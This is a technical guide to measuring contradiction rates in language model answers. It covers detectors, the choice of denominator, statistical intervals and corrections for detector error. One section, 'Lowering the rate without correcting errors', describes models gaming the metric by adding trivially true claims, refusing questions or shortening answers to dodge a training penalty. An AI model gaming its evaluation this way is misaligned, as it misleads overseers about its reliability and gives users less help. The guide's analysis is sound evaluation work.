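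An answer can add a claim that is compatible with the reference. For example, the model outputs, "Three weeks after transplanting, 60 kg of urea per hectare will help the rice produce more shoots." This sentence contains two claims, one about the dose and one about shoots. The reference supports the dose but contains nothing about shoots, so the second claim is unverifiable and no rule for contradictions applies to it.

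The model may give a dose for a different crop stage: "Apply 25 kg of urea per hectare when the flower heads begin to form." Read literally, rule 2 makes this a contradiction, because the quantities differ by more than a factor of two and none of the exclusions mentions growth stage. That verdict is wrong, because the dose for day 21 and a dose for a later stage can both be correct.

The evaluator still has to look for a reference fact about the later stage. In DG-EVAL's example, the farmer applies 120 kg in two doses, with 60 kg on day 45. Some rice varieties begin to form flower heads at about that time, and for those the claim would contradict the fact about the second dose. Faster varieties form them earlier. If the farmer didn't name a variety, an agronomist should decide. If no agronomist is available, the claim stays unverifiable.

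### Three kinds of detector

A language model applies DG-EVAL's rules, but evaluators can also use a small trained classifier or fixed arithmetic.

**Trained classifiers** take a passage and a claim and return a label. They are fast and take little compute, but many were trained on pairs of single sentences and perform poorly on long documents. *Zero-shot Factual Consistency Evaluation Across Domains* (2024) describes how the developers of MiniCheck, a well-known small checker, made training examples with GPT-4. The model wrote pairs of sentences that jointly support a fact, and the developers built documents around them. They then left out part of a pair to produce a document that no longer supported the fact.

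Such a document doesn't address part of the claim, but it doesn't necessarily contradict it. Like *TRUE*, the 2024 paper's own checkers give neutral and contradicted claims the same label. Such checkers can't measure a contradiction rate, but they can still save money by filtering out supported claims, so a slower three-label detector has fewer to judge.

**Language model judges** handle paraphrase better and can follow a written rubric. In *Verifiable by Construction*, the judge may use only the quoted guideline text, and a sentence counts as contradicted if the text contradicts any point in it. The rubric also distinguishes claims that overstate a point in the quote from claims that add one. An added point is unverifiable under the three verdicts used here. Overstatement is harder to classify, for example when a guideline suggests considering a treatment and the model calls it recommended.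 The cardiology researchers counted such changes in strength as real errors, and other evaluators should state how they classify them.

Small differences in how strictly a judge model interprets evidence can change many verdicts. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) tested judges on a fixed set of evidence, and one with 27 billion parameters answered "not enough information" on 59 of 105 supported claims. In one case, its stated reason was that the passages didn't mention the specific names in the claim, whereas for the annotators and a smaller model, identifying the event was enough.

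*The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (2026), which sets out the tasks of a fact-checking competition, cites studies in which language models verified numerical claims less reliably than other claims. Step-by-step reasoning may help. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, reasoning versions of Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5 scored 100 on ambiguous numerical claims, against 81 and 94 for the ordinary versions, but they did worse on ambiguous claims that depended on background knowledge. The numerical scores mostly differ by multiples of about six points, which suggests that the category contains very few claims.

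With **fixed rules**, a program does the arithmetic. *VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026) checks financial answers against XBRL, the machine-readable labels on figures in company filings. A language model proposes the figures and formula needed to answer the question. VeriFin accepts a figure only if its reporting period and unit match the question, and takes the formula from the question, the filing or a documented definition. A solver then compares the formula's result with the answer being checked. If VeriFin can't establish a figure or a formula, it abstains.

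For example, Apple's filing lists 2025 operating expenses of $34,550 million for research and development and $27,601 million for selling and administration, so the correct total is $62,151 million. The tolerance is half a unit in the last place that the filing reports, here $0.5 million. That rule would reject a correctly rounded answer of "$62.2 billion", so evaluators who check conversational answers should base the tolerance on the precision of the answer instead.

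Hall and colleagues compared VeriFin with a language model judge and two earlier verifiers on 600 questions answered by Qwen3-30B. The last two columns below are calculated from their published counts and percentages, so some entries are approximate.

| Detector | Answers decided | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Share of rejections that were justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model judge | 600 | 87 | about 200 | 42% |
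| FinDVer | 600 | 34 | about 107 | 65% |
| VerifierFC | 172 | 27 | about 25 | 63% |
| VeriFin | 598 | 0 | 63 | 79% |

Hall and colleagues emphasise that VeriFin accepted no wrong answers, which matters most to a firm deciding whether to use a figure. For a contradiction rate, the correct answers it rejected matter just as much, because each adds a false contradiction. VeriFin rejected some of them because it matched them to the wrong period, an error that exact arithmetic can't fix. For example, it checked a correct answer for 2025 against figures for 2026.

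Wrongly rejected answers distort the measured error rate more when the tested model makes few errors. GPT-5.5 answered nearly all of the same 600 questions correctly. VeriFin rejected 37 of its correct answers and at most three wrong ones, so counting every rejection as an error would give an error rate of over 6%, when the true rate was about 0.5%.

The 600 questions also suit VeriFin unusually well, because Hall and colleagues built them from the same calculation links in filings that VeriFin uses. On 403 questions from another collection, VeriFin abstained on about a fifth of Qwen3-30B's answers.

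Because these methods have different strengths, a checker can combine them. Once a language model has identified the subject and conditions of each claim, fixed rules can compare doses, dates and amounts. For claims without numbers, a small classifier can handle the easy ones first, and the language model can judge the rest.

### Retrieval errors and judgement errors

A detector may give a wrong verdict because it failed to find the evidence or because it misread what it found. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) separated these two causes on 293 claims, 193 from FEVER and its adversarial successor FEVER 2.0 and 100 real-world claims from AVeriTeC. One open model with nine billion parameters judged them all.

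The researchers ran the test twice. The system first searched small stores that held only the evidence selected by the original annotators, then searched the full sources. These were about 21 million Wikipedia passages and, for AVeriTeC, a large archive of web pages. The table shows where the errors arose on the 228 claims that had annotated evidence.

| What happened | Small stores | Full sources |
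|---|---|---|
| The evidence was not in the store | 0 | 37 |
| The search did not find it | 0 | 28 |
| The system found it but did not pass it to the judge | 2 | 3 |
| Technical failure | 4 | 2 |
| The judge had complete evidence, but the final verdict was wrong | 56 | 20 |
| Total errors | 62 | 90 |

With the small stores, 56 of the 62 errors occurred when the system had complete evidence, so better search could not have prevented those 56. The columns aren't fully comparable, because for AVeriTeC the second column measures whether the system reached the cited web pages, not whether it found the relevant text on them.

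Pavlíček and colleagues also varied how the system decides what to search for and when to stop. In the small stores, the more elaborate methods made two to nine times as many model calls as a single search but did not consistently improve accuracy. In the full sources, none of them recovered the accuracy the system had lost.

Some of the judgement errors came from a program that checked each of the judge's replies and replaced the verdict with "not enough information" if the reply didn't back it up. Thirty-three claims ended with that label although the judge had complete evidence to support or refute them. The judge had abstained on 15 of these, and the program had replaced a firm verdict on the other 18. One of the program's rules checked who had said what whenever a claim contained a reporting verb. It mistook "states" for a verb in a claim about revenue going to the states of Nigeria.

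In another case, the judge's reasoning correctly refuted a claim about Labor Day, but its verdict field read "supported". The program detected the inconsistency and changed the verdict to "not enough information", which left a real contradiction out of the count. Evaluators who use such checks should save the verdicts from both before and after the check.

Searching the full sources produced the opposite error. Annotators had labelled 65 claims in the two FEVER collections "not enough information". The system gave 49 of them that label when it searched the small stores, but only 14 when it searched all of Wikipedia. With Wikipedia, it judged 48 of the other 51 "supported" or "refuted". The small stores held nothing on the subjects of 39 of these claims, whereas Wikipedia had pages on those subjects. Pavlíček and colleagues did not check whether the new verdicts were justified, so some may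 be correct. They had also used the 293 claims while developing the system, so the exact rates are a poor guide to other detectors.

### When missing evidence looks like conflict

A detector that sees only retrieved passages can't tell whether a fact is absent from the reference or the search missed it. Most search methods return the closest passages they can find, even if none is relevant. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* withheld the evidence for a claim about veganism, but the judge still received eight items written for other claims. A detector in that position may mistake a passage about another crop or patient group for a refutation.

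Partial evidence can cause the same error. Suppose one reference fact is that crops should not be sprayed during flowering, and another is that a particular product may be used then in the evening. If the search returns only the first, a correct recommendation to use that product in the evening looks like a contradiction.

A detector that can answer only "true" or "false" has no way to mark a claim as lacking evidence. Huang, DeLucia and colleagues gave their detector the five closest medical passages for each claim and asked for one of those two answers. It marked true claims false mainly because it lacked relevant passages. An evaluator who counted those verdicts as contradictions would overstate the contradiction rate.

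To reduce the risk, the detector needs "unverifiable" as a third option. It should also have to identify the reference fact that conflicts with the claim and confirm that both concern the same subject and conditions. Running a second search when the first reference doesn't settle a claim, as Jang and colleagues did, also helps.

Evaluators can test whether a detector mistakes missing evidence for conflict by taking claims that the reference supports, removing the supporting facts from the reference and running the detector again. The correct verdict is then "unverifiable", so any verdict of "contradicted" is an example of this mistake.

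## Counting contradictions and choosing the base of the rate

Once every claim has a verdict, the evaluator counts the contradictions and divides the count by a base. The choice of base can make the published rate several times larger or smaller, even if the model's answers stay the same.

In an invented example, an assistant advises farmers on pesticides and fertilisers. An evaluator collects 1,000 of its answers, which contain 8,000 claims. The detector flags 363 of the claims as contradicted, and these appear in 310 of the answers. Some flags will be false alarms, but the counting works the same way before and after the evaluator corrects for them.

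### Four bases

| Base | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | contradicted claims ÷ all claims | 363 ÷ 8,000 = 4.5% |
| Answers | answers with at least one contradicted claim ÷ all answers | 310 ÷ 1,000 = 31% |
| 100 answers | 100 × contradicted claims ÷ all answers | 36 per 100 answers |
| Reference facts | contradicted reference facts ÷ all reference facts for the questions | depends on the reference set |

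A press release could correctly state that more than 95% of the assistant's claims passed the check, and a critic could correctly reply that nearly a third of its answers failed.

The rate per claim estimates how likely a randomly chosen claim is to be wrong. A farmer reads a whole answer, so the rate per answer is closer to the farmer's risk. The rate per 100 answers suits whoever has to correct the mistakes, because it counts all of them. This last rate isn't a percentage, so it can exceed 100.

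To calculate the rate per reference fact, the evaluator checks whether the answer contradicts each reference fact. The number of contradicted facts can differ from the number of contradicted claims. For example, if an answer gives the same wrong dose three times, three claims contradict one reference fact. If one claim gets both the dose and the date wrong, it may contradict two reference facts.

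A formula links the first two rows of the table. If every claim has the same probability *p* of being contradicted, independently of the others, an answer with *n* claims contains at least one contradiction with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 4.5% and eight claims per answer, this probability is 31%, as in the example. At the same rate per claim, 90% of answers with 50 claims would contain a contradiction.

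Real contradictions tend to cluster, and the formula fails when they do. In *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026) had four AI agents each write 360 memos, one per company per quarter for 30 companies over 12 quarters. The researchers checked 77,272 claims against the company documents the agents had used.

| Agent | Claims per memo | Claims contradicted | Memos with a contradiction | Contradictions per 100 memos |
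|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.5) | 63.2 | 1.77% | 36.9% | 112 |
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4.6) | 49.8 | 1.28% | 40.6% | 64 |
| DeepSeek (V4-Pro) | 48.4 | 1.17% | 40.3% | 57 |
| Qwen (3.8-flash) | 53.3 | 1.19% | 41.1% | 63 |

Codex has the highest contradiction rate per claim but the lowest per memo. If its contradictions were independent, the formula would give about 68% of its memos at least one, but only 37% had any. For the other three agents, the formula gives 43% to 47%, much closer to what Luo and colleagues found. Codex wrote 25 memos with six or more contradictions, and no other agent wrote more than one such memo.

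Much of the difference comes from Codex falsely stating that a company had not disclosed some figure. These statements made up 132 of its 402 contradicted claims. In a memo on Home Depot, for example, Codex listed comparable sales growth as "not disclosed" in three sections, although the earnings release gave it as 0.8%. Without those 132 statements, Codex's rate per claim would be about 1.2%, similar to the others' rates.

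Evaluators have to decide in advance whether a mistake that appears three times in one answer counts once or three times. Counting it once better measures what the model gets wrong, while counting every appearance is better for measuring how much text someone has to correct.

Codex's lead in the rate per memo could also easily be due to chance, since it had 133 affected memos and the other agents each had 145 to 148.

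### Pooling claims or averaging over answers

Evaluators can calculate a rate per claim in two ways:

- *Pooled rate*: add up the contradicted claims in all the answers, then divide by the total number of claims.
- *Average rate*: work out the share of contradicted claims in each answer, then take the mean of those shares.

Suppose one answer contains two claims, one of them contradicted, and another contains 18 claims, all correct. The pooled rate is 1 in 20, or 5%. The average of the two answers' rates, 50% and 0%, is 25%. The two methods agree when all answers have the same number of claims, but differ when mistakes are more common in short answers or in long ones.

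Pooling the claims from all answers gives every claim the same weight, so a few very long answers can dominate the result. Averaging the rates for each answer gives every question the same weight, but one mistake in a two-claim answer then counts as much as nine in an 18-claim answer. An answer that contains no claims, such as a refusal, also has no rate to average, and entering zero for it lowers the average compared with leaving it out.

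### What belongs in the base

"All claims" is ambiguous too. Luo and colleagues include in the base statements that direct fact-checking can't settle, which made up 19% of Codex's claims and 8% of Claude's. Leaving these out raises Codex's rate from 1.77% to 2.18% but Claude's only from 1.28% to 1.40%, so the gap between the two agents grows by more than half.

Unverifiable claims have a similar effect. If the reference facts cover only half of a model's claims, removing the unverifiable half from the base doubles the rate. The higher rate covers only the claims that could be checked, while the lower one covers all the model's claims. Readers who know the share of unverifiable claims can convert one rate into the other.

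Filtering before the final check creates the same ambiguity for whole documents. *Privacy Washing* (2026) looked for companies whose privacy policies contradict themselves. In one collection of 123 companies, 60 reached the panel of judges, which confirmed contradictions at 15. That is 25% of the companies judged and 12.2% of the collection. Using the lower figure as the rate for the collection means assuming that the 63 companies filtered out earlier had no contradictions, while the higher figure covers only companies that the filter had selected as suspicious.

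### How to read K-QA's scores

*K-QA*'s "hallucination rate" looks like a percentage of statements, but it almost certainly isn't one. Manes and colleagues define the score of an answer as follows:

Hall(answer) = number of reference statements that the answer contradicts

The result is a count between zero and the number of statements for the question, which averages about eight. Manes and colleagues then aggregate the counts over all the questions but don't state the divisor.

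GPT-3.5 got the best score, 15.4, with three worked examples in its prompt and access to a searchable collection of public medical documents. The paper reports that the model contradicted roughly 30 of the 1,589 statements, whereas reading 15.4 as a percentage of statements would give about 245.

A count of 31 contradictions fits both figures, because 31 divided by 201 questions is 0.154. On this reading, 15.4 is the number of contradictions per 100 questions, and the rate per reference fact is 31 ÷ 1,589, or about 2%. The count of 31 is inferred, but the other scores support it. Each of the 13 published scores matches a whole number of contradictions per 201 questions, expressed as a percentage and rounded to one decimal place. Only about one in five values with one decimal place would match by chance. The worst score, 56.7 for the medical model MedAlpaca, corresponds to 114 contradictions,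 or about 7% of the reference facts.

The scores are better read as contradictions per 100 questions, because the published formula counts statements. Without the formula, the scores could also be read as a count of answers with at least one contradiction.

### Abstentions

The system that scored 15.4 declined to answer 4% of the questions, or eight of the 201. Dividing its 31 contradictions by the remaining 193 questions gives 16.1, the score Manes and colleagues report for answered questions only.

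That change is small, but the same correction can reverse a ranking. Plain GPT-4 answered every question and had 23.9 contradictions per 100 questions. GPT-4 with document search seems slightly better at 22.9, but it declined 17 questions. If none of those refusals counted as a contradiction, its 46 contradictions came from 184 answers, or 25.0 per 100 answers. With document search, the model answered less often, and its answers contained slightly more contradictions.

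A system that refuses every question gets a perfect score of zero, because an empty answer contradicts nothing. Only its coverage of the must-have statements, which is also zero, would show that it answered nothing.

Evaluators can reasonably divide the number of contradictions by all questions or by answered questions only. The first rate shows how often people who consult the system receive a contradiction, and the second shows how likely an answer is to contain one. A reader who has one of these rates and the abstention rate can calculate the other.

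*MedMemoryBench* uses a third divisor, the number of questions that a system failed to answer correctly:

hallucination rate = wrong answers that were not refusals ÷ (wrong answers + refusals)

This formula leaves out correct answers, so it doesn't measure how often a system misleads users. A system that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on the other ten has a hallucination rate of 100%. A system that answers 40 correctly, guesses wrongly on 30 and declines 30 has a rate of only 50%, although it misleads users three times as often.

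The measure is more useful for comparing systems that are about equally accurate. HippoRAG-v2 and ReMem, two methods that give a model a memory of a patient's history, each answered about 34% of the questions correctly in the benchmark's noise-free setting. Their hallucination rates were 92% and 60%, so ReMem declined to answer far more often when it didn't have the right answer. The benchmark recognises refusals by searching for typical phrases, so an unusually worded refusal would count as a hallucination.

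### Lowering the rate without correcting errors

A model can lower its rate per claim by adding claims that are almost certain to be true. Suppose the invented assistant adds four safe statements to every answer, such as advice to wear gloves and to keep the bottle away from children. The number of claims rises from 8,000 to 12,000, and the rate per claim falls from 4.5% to 3.0%, although the answers still contain all 363 contradictions. The rate per answer stays at 31% because the same answers still contain contradictions.

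Saying less lowers the rate per answer. If the assistant declined a random half of the questions, about 155 answers would contain a contradiction instead of 310, and the rate over all questions would fall to 15.5%. The rate per claim would stay at about 4.5%. An assistant that replaced every dose with "follow the label" could lower both rates but would be of little use. Readers can detect these tactics if a report gives both rates, the number of claims per answer and the share of reference facts covered.

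*Core* (2024) raises a similar concern about fact precision, which a model might inflate by stating obvious facts or repeating whatever is most likely to be true. The problem gets worse when developers train a model to lower its contradiction rate, because training then rewards any shortcut that lowers it.

*Baichuan-M3* (2026), a report on a Chinese medical model, describes both shortcuts. When the training reward includes a penalty equal to hallucinated claims divided by all claims, a model can add correct but low-value statements, or it can shorten its answers to avoid the penalty. The developers changed the reward in three ways:

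1. *Clustering.* A program groups claims that have nearly the same meaning and keeps one from each group, so repeating a safe claim no longer helps.
2. *Weighting.* Each remaining claim gets a weight according to how closely it matches the most similar sentence in the answer. The penalty is the total weight of the refuted and uncertain claims, divided by the total weight of all claims.
3. *Gating.* The penalty is close to zero when an answer's score for medical quality is well below 0.75, and applies almost in full above 0.95. A short, unhelpful answer therefore gains little by avoiding errors.

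In the developers' comparison, the hallucination rate rose to about 8% when training included no penalty. A constant penalty reduced the rate but badly damaged medical reasoning. The new reward brought the rate down to about 3.5%, with only a small loss in the quality score.

Clustering doesn't stop every kind of padding, because a new safe claim forms its own cluster and enlarges the divisor. The weights don't prevent this either, because a claim with its own sentence matches that sentence closely and gets a high weight.

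In specialist fields, clustering can also merge claims that need to stay separate. The developers warn that their system for reusing earlier verdicts, which compares meanings as clustering does, may treat claims with slightly different doses as equivalent. An evaluator who clusters farming claims should therefore also require the numbers and units to match.

For its published test results, *Baichuan-M3* uses a different formula, without clusters:

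weighted rate = (1.0 × refuted claims + 0.5 × uncertain claims) ÷ all claims

| Model | Refuted | Uncertain | Weighted rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M3 | 2.45% | 2.07% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.2-High | 2.37% | 2.78% | 3.8% |

Baichuan-M3 has the lower weighted rate, but GPT-5.2-High has a slightly smaller share of refuted claims. The order depends on the weight of 0.5, which counts two uncertain claims as one refuted claim. With a weight of 0.1, GPT-5.2-High would have a marginally lower rate. Readers can work this out because the developers publish both shares, and anyone who reports a weighted rate should do the same.

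### When contradictions are rare

Specialist tests often find fewer than ten contradictions, which makes the rates very uncertain. Singh and colleagues checked for contradictions on 200 questions about pesticides. They report a rate of 3.2% (about six contradictions) for the untrained models and 1.4% (about three) for models trained on golden facts, whose output a second model had rewritten as conversational advice. They describe the result as preliminary.

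The base of the 1.4% and 3.2% rates is unclear. It is unlikely to be claims, since even at five claims per answer, 1.4% would mean 14 contradictions across 200 answers. Questions are a more likely base, but 1.4% and 3.2% of 200 questions are 2.8 and 6.4, which aren't whole numbers. This may be because the figures are averages over several models. A footnote makes the base less clear by linking the rates to the number of facts per answer, which would matter only if the base were facts.

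Suppose that three of 200 answers contained a contradiction in one group and six of 200 in the other. The usual exact method, the Clopper–Pearson interval, gives these 95% confidence intervals:

| Group | Answers with a contradiction | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 3 of 200 | 1.5% | 0.3% to 4.3% |
| Untrained | 6 of 200 | 3.0% | 1.1% to 6.4% |

The intervals overlap over most of their length. Fisher's exact test, which is suited to small counts, gives *p* ≈ 0.5, meaning that a split at least as uneven as three against six would arise about half the time if both groups had the same true rate. Training may well have halved the contradictions, but these data are also consistent with no effect or even a modest increase.

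An evaluator can calculate in advance how many questions a comparison needs. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula that takes the following form when two systems with true rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ answer separate sets of *n* questions each:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The value 1.96 sets the risk of a false positive at 5%, and 0.84 gives the study 80% power, meaning it would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. Each system needs about 1,500 questions for rates of 1.5% and 3.0%, and about 1,100 for the published rates of 1.4% and 3.2%, which are slightly further apart. With 200 questions per system, the chance of detecting the smaller gap is less than one in five.

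Expert reference facts are expensive. *K-QA* cost about $147 per question, so 1,500 questions of the same kind would cost around $220,000. An evaluator who can only afford a smaller set can still publish a rate with its interval, but shouldn't claim that one system contradicts the experts less often than another.

Finding no contradictions leaves uncertainty too. If the true rate is *p*, the probability of seeing none in *n* independent answers is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3 ÷ *n* (the *rule of three*). After 200 answers without a contradiction, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%. At that rate, a service that gives 10,000 answers a day would contradict verified facts in about 150 of them. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 answers without a contradiction.

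### Claims from the same answer are not independent

In the invented example, the 95% interval of 4.1% to 5.0% around the rate of 4.5% assumes that the 8,000 claims are independent, but claims in the same answer share a question, a crop and often a mistake. A model that confuses two products may get the dose, the timing and the safety interval all wrong, and these three contradictions are closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

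Miller recommends *clustered standard errors*, which take the group as the unit. For contradiction rates, the calculation has four steps:

1. Give each claim the value 1 if it is contradicted and 0 if it isn't, then subtract the overall rate.
2. Add up the results within each answer.
3. Square each answer's total and add the squares together.
4. Take the square root and divide it by the total number of claims.

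The 95% interval is the rate plus or minus 1.96 times this standard error. If contradictions cluster in some answers, those answers have large totals, and squaring gives them heavy weight.

When every answer contains eight claims, 363 contradictions spread over 310 answers leave the interval almost unchanged, because chance alone would spread them about as widely. If they fell in only 120 answers, the interval would widen to between 3.8% and 5.3%. Miller found larger effects on real tests, including a clustered standard error three times the ordinary one on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage.

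Resampling is an alternative that also works when answers differ in length. The evaluator draws 1,000 answers at random from the original 1,000, allowing repeats and keeping each answer's claims together, and calculates the rate. After repeating this a few thousand times, the evaluator takes the middle 95% of the rates as the interval.

The right unit for resampling may be larger than a single answer. If 40 farmers ask about imidacloprid in different words, one error in the model can produce 40 contradictions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) therefore resamples questions together with all their paraphrases. It cites a finding by Messing that standard errors from typical evaluations of language models are 40% to 60% too small. The correct intervals would be roughly 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide.

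A model may give the right dose on one run and the wrong one on the next. Averaging several runs of the same question reduces the uncertainty from this variation, but not the uncertainty about how the model would do on questions outside the test. Miller advises averaging the runs for each question first and then calculating the standard error across questions. Counting five runs of 200 questions as 1,000 independent answers would make the result look more precise than it is.

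Miller also advises against lowering a model's temperature, which controls how much its answers vary, just to get steadier results. A lower temperature can change the rate being measured, and farmers will use the assistant at its normal setting.

### Comparing systems on the same questions

When two systems answer the same questions, the evaluator should compare them question by question. Some questions are hard for every model, and a paired comparison removes the noise that this shared difficulty causes. Miller calls this a "free" gain in precision because it needs no additional answers.

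McNemar's test compares two systems on the same questions when the outcome is yes or no, such as whether an answer contains a contradiction. It uses only the questions on which exactly one system contradicts the reference. If the systems are equally reliable, each should produce the contradiction in about half of these questions.

Pairing can greatly reduce the number of questions needed. With the earlier rates of 1.5% and 3.0%, about 500 questions would be enough, instead of 1,500 for each system, if the worse system contradicted the facts on every question where the better one did. In practice the overlap will be smaller, so pairing will save fewer questions.

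A paired test would not have settled the pesticide comparison. Even if the trained system's three contradictions all fell on questions that the untrained system also got wrong, the two would differ on only three questions, all in favour of training. Three tosses of a fair coin land the same way a quarter of the time, so *p* would be 0.25. With no overlap, *p* would be about 0.5, as before.

Comparing many systems increases the risk of a false alarm. Four systems make six pairs. If none of the systems differed, six independent tests at the 5% level would still produce at least one "significant" result about a quarter of the time. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, tests every pair, including those the user might have preferred not to report, and adjusts the results for the number of tests. It can also calculate the required sample size in advance.

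*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends Miller's paired method to a single test of whether any of several systems differ. For grouped questions, it offers a statistical model that assumes the same amount of similarity within every group. If some groups are much more uniform than others, such as 40 near-identical questions on one pesticide and ten varied ones on another, Miller's clustered formula is safer because it takes the similarity directly from the data.

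## Measuring and correcting the detector's mistakes

The invented assistant's rate of 4.5% is the share of its claims that the detector flagged. The share that really contradict the reference facts may be quite different, because the detector misses some contradictions and flags some clean claims (those without a contradiction). *Sensitivity* is the share of real contradictions that the detector flags, and *specificity* is the share of clean claims that it leaves unflagged.

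### Why most flags can be false alarms

Suppose the detector has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97, and 2% of the assistant's 8,000 claims really contradict the reference.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicted | 128 | 32 | 160 |
| Clean | 235 | 7,605 | 7,840 |
| Total | 363 | 7,637 | 8,000 |

Only 128 of the 363 flags mark a real contradiction, so the *flag precision* is 35%. The detector wrongly flags only 3% of clean claims, but precision is low because there are 49 clean claims for every contradicted one.

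The interval of 4.1% to 5.0% around the flagged rate doesn't include the true rate of 2%, because it accounts for random variation in which claims the evaluator collected but not for the detector's mistakes. Collecting more claims would only narrow the interval around the wrong rate.

Flags from the same detector become less reliable as the tested model improves:

| True rate | Flagged rate | Flag precision |
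|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.7% | 75% |
| 5% | 6.9% | 58% |
| 2% | 4.5% | 35% |
| 1% | 3.8% | 21% |
| 0% | 3.0% | 0% |

If a developer halved the assistant's contradictions, from 2% to 1% of claims, the flagged rate would fall only from 4.5% to 3.8%. The detector would still flag 3% of the claims made by a model that never contradicted the reference.

The flagged rate can also be too low. With this detector, this happens when the true rate exceeds about 13%, because missed contradictions then outnumber false alarms.

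### The Rogan–Gladen correction

An evaluator who knows the sensitivity and specificity can work back from the flagged rate to the true rate. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. If *p* is the true contradiction rate, the flags come from two groups of claims:

flagged rate = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)

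Collecting the terms in *p* gives:

flagged rate = *p* × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

Solving for *p* gives the correction:

*p* = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the invented assistant, this is (0.0454 + 0.97 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.0154 ÷ 0.77, or 2.0%.

The denominator, Youden's *J*, is 1 for a perfect detector. It is 0 for a detector that flags clean claims as often as contradicted ones, and no formula can recover the true rate from that detector's flags. If the flagged rate is lower than 1 − specificity, the corrected rate is negative, which means that either the true rate is close to zero or the specificity estimate is wrong for these claims.

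*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends this correction when a language model grades another model's answers. Its formulas correct an accuracy score, so sensitivity refers to correct answers. Anyone who applies them to a contradiction rate has to swap sensitivity and specificity.

In practice, the evaluator estimates sensitivity and specificity from *calibration claims*, which both people and the detector have labelled. Suppose there are 200 contradicted calibration claims, of which the detector flags 160, and 1,000 clean ones, of which it flags 30. With the roles swapped, Lee and colleagues' formula for the variance of the corrected rate is:

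variance = [*f*(1 − *f*) ÷ *n* + (1 − *p*)² × *b*(1 − *b*) ÷ 1,000 + *p*² × *a*(1 − *a*) ÷ 200] ÷ *J*²

Here *f* is the flagged rate, *n* is the number of claims (8,000), *a* is the sensitivity and *b* is the specificity. The standard error is 0.75 percentage points, so the 95% interval around 2.0% is about 0.5% to 3.5%. Lee and colleagues also give a version with small adjustments to the counts, which yields 0.4% to 3.4%. Both versions treat claims as independent, so the interval should be wider if contradictions cluster in a few answers.

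About 83% of this variance comes from uncertainty about specificity. The corrected rate would be 0.7% if specificity were 0.96 instead of 0.97, and 3.3% if it were 0.98. Sensitivity matters much less, since values of 0.70 and 0.90 give corrected rates of 2.3% and 1.8%.

Extra labelling should therefore go to clean claims. Labelling 5,000 of them instead of 1,000 would narrow the interval to between 1.1% and 2.9%, whereas labelling five times as many contradicted claims would barely change it. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a pilot set of about ten claims of each type to work out the best split. Ten clean claims are too few here, because a detector with a specificity of 0.97 would classify all ten correctly about three times out of four.

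### The cardiology audit

Real detectors can produce as many false alarms as the invented one. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* describes a test in which GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions without access to the guidelines. Of these, 100 described patients from published case reports and 60 asked about specific facts. GPT-4.1-mini split the answers into claims and compared each claim with the five closest guideline passages. The researchers ran each of four retrieval set-ups three times, for a total of 1,920 answer checks.

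They then examined all 606 flags from the first pass, before the system rewrote any flagged claims.

| Result of the audit | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The claim contradicts the guideline | 284 | 47% |
| The claim agrees with the guideline (detector error) | 235 | 39% |
| The claim is correct according to another source and doesn't directly conflict with the guideline | 50 | 8% |
| The claim follows a different version of the guideline | 37 | 6% |

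The researchers don't count version mismatches as real errors. Counting them as contradictions of the current guideline would raise flag precision from 47% to 53%.

Many of the flags concern the same claim in different set-ups or runs. After the researchers grouped repeats, 160 distinct claims remained, of which 59 (37%) were real errors. This is lower than the 47% for individual flags because real errors were flagged more often, on average, than the other claims.

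| Retrieval set-up | Flags | Real errors among them | Flag precision | Distinct errors caught, of 59 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole tables and sections | 141 | 63 | 44.7% | 42 |
| Smaller passages | 154 | 72 | 46.8% | 42 |
| Smaller passages, filtered by guideline | 157 | 71 | 45.2% | 43 |
| Smaller passages, filtered by guideline and section | 154 | 78 | 50.6% | 47 |

With about 150 flags per set-up, the section filter's lead of up to six percentage points in precision could be due to chance. The filter also needed the section each question came from, and a detector in use may not have that information. Agreement between set-ups was a stronger signal. Of the claims flagged in all four set-ups, 56% were real errors, compared with 26% of those flagged in only one.

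A single run caught 36% to 41% of the 59 errors, depending on the set-up, and three runs together caught 71% to 80%. Of the errors that a set-up caught in at least one run, only about one in eight was caught in all three.

These percentages only approximate sensitivity. All 59 errors had been flagged at least once, so the total leaves out any error that every run and set-up missed. Each run also seems to have started with a newly written answer, and GPT-5.4 may not have made the same errors each time. Some apparent misses may therefore be cases where the new answer didn't contain the error.

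**Types of error.** Most of the 59 errors were near misses:

- 25 had a wrong number, such as a threshold or dose.
- 14 changed the strength or logic of a recommendation, for example by turning "should be considered" into "is recommended".
- 8 gave the wrong class of recommendation or level of evidence.
- 6 applied a statement to the wrong group of patients.
- 6 cited a part of the guideline for something it doesn't contain.

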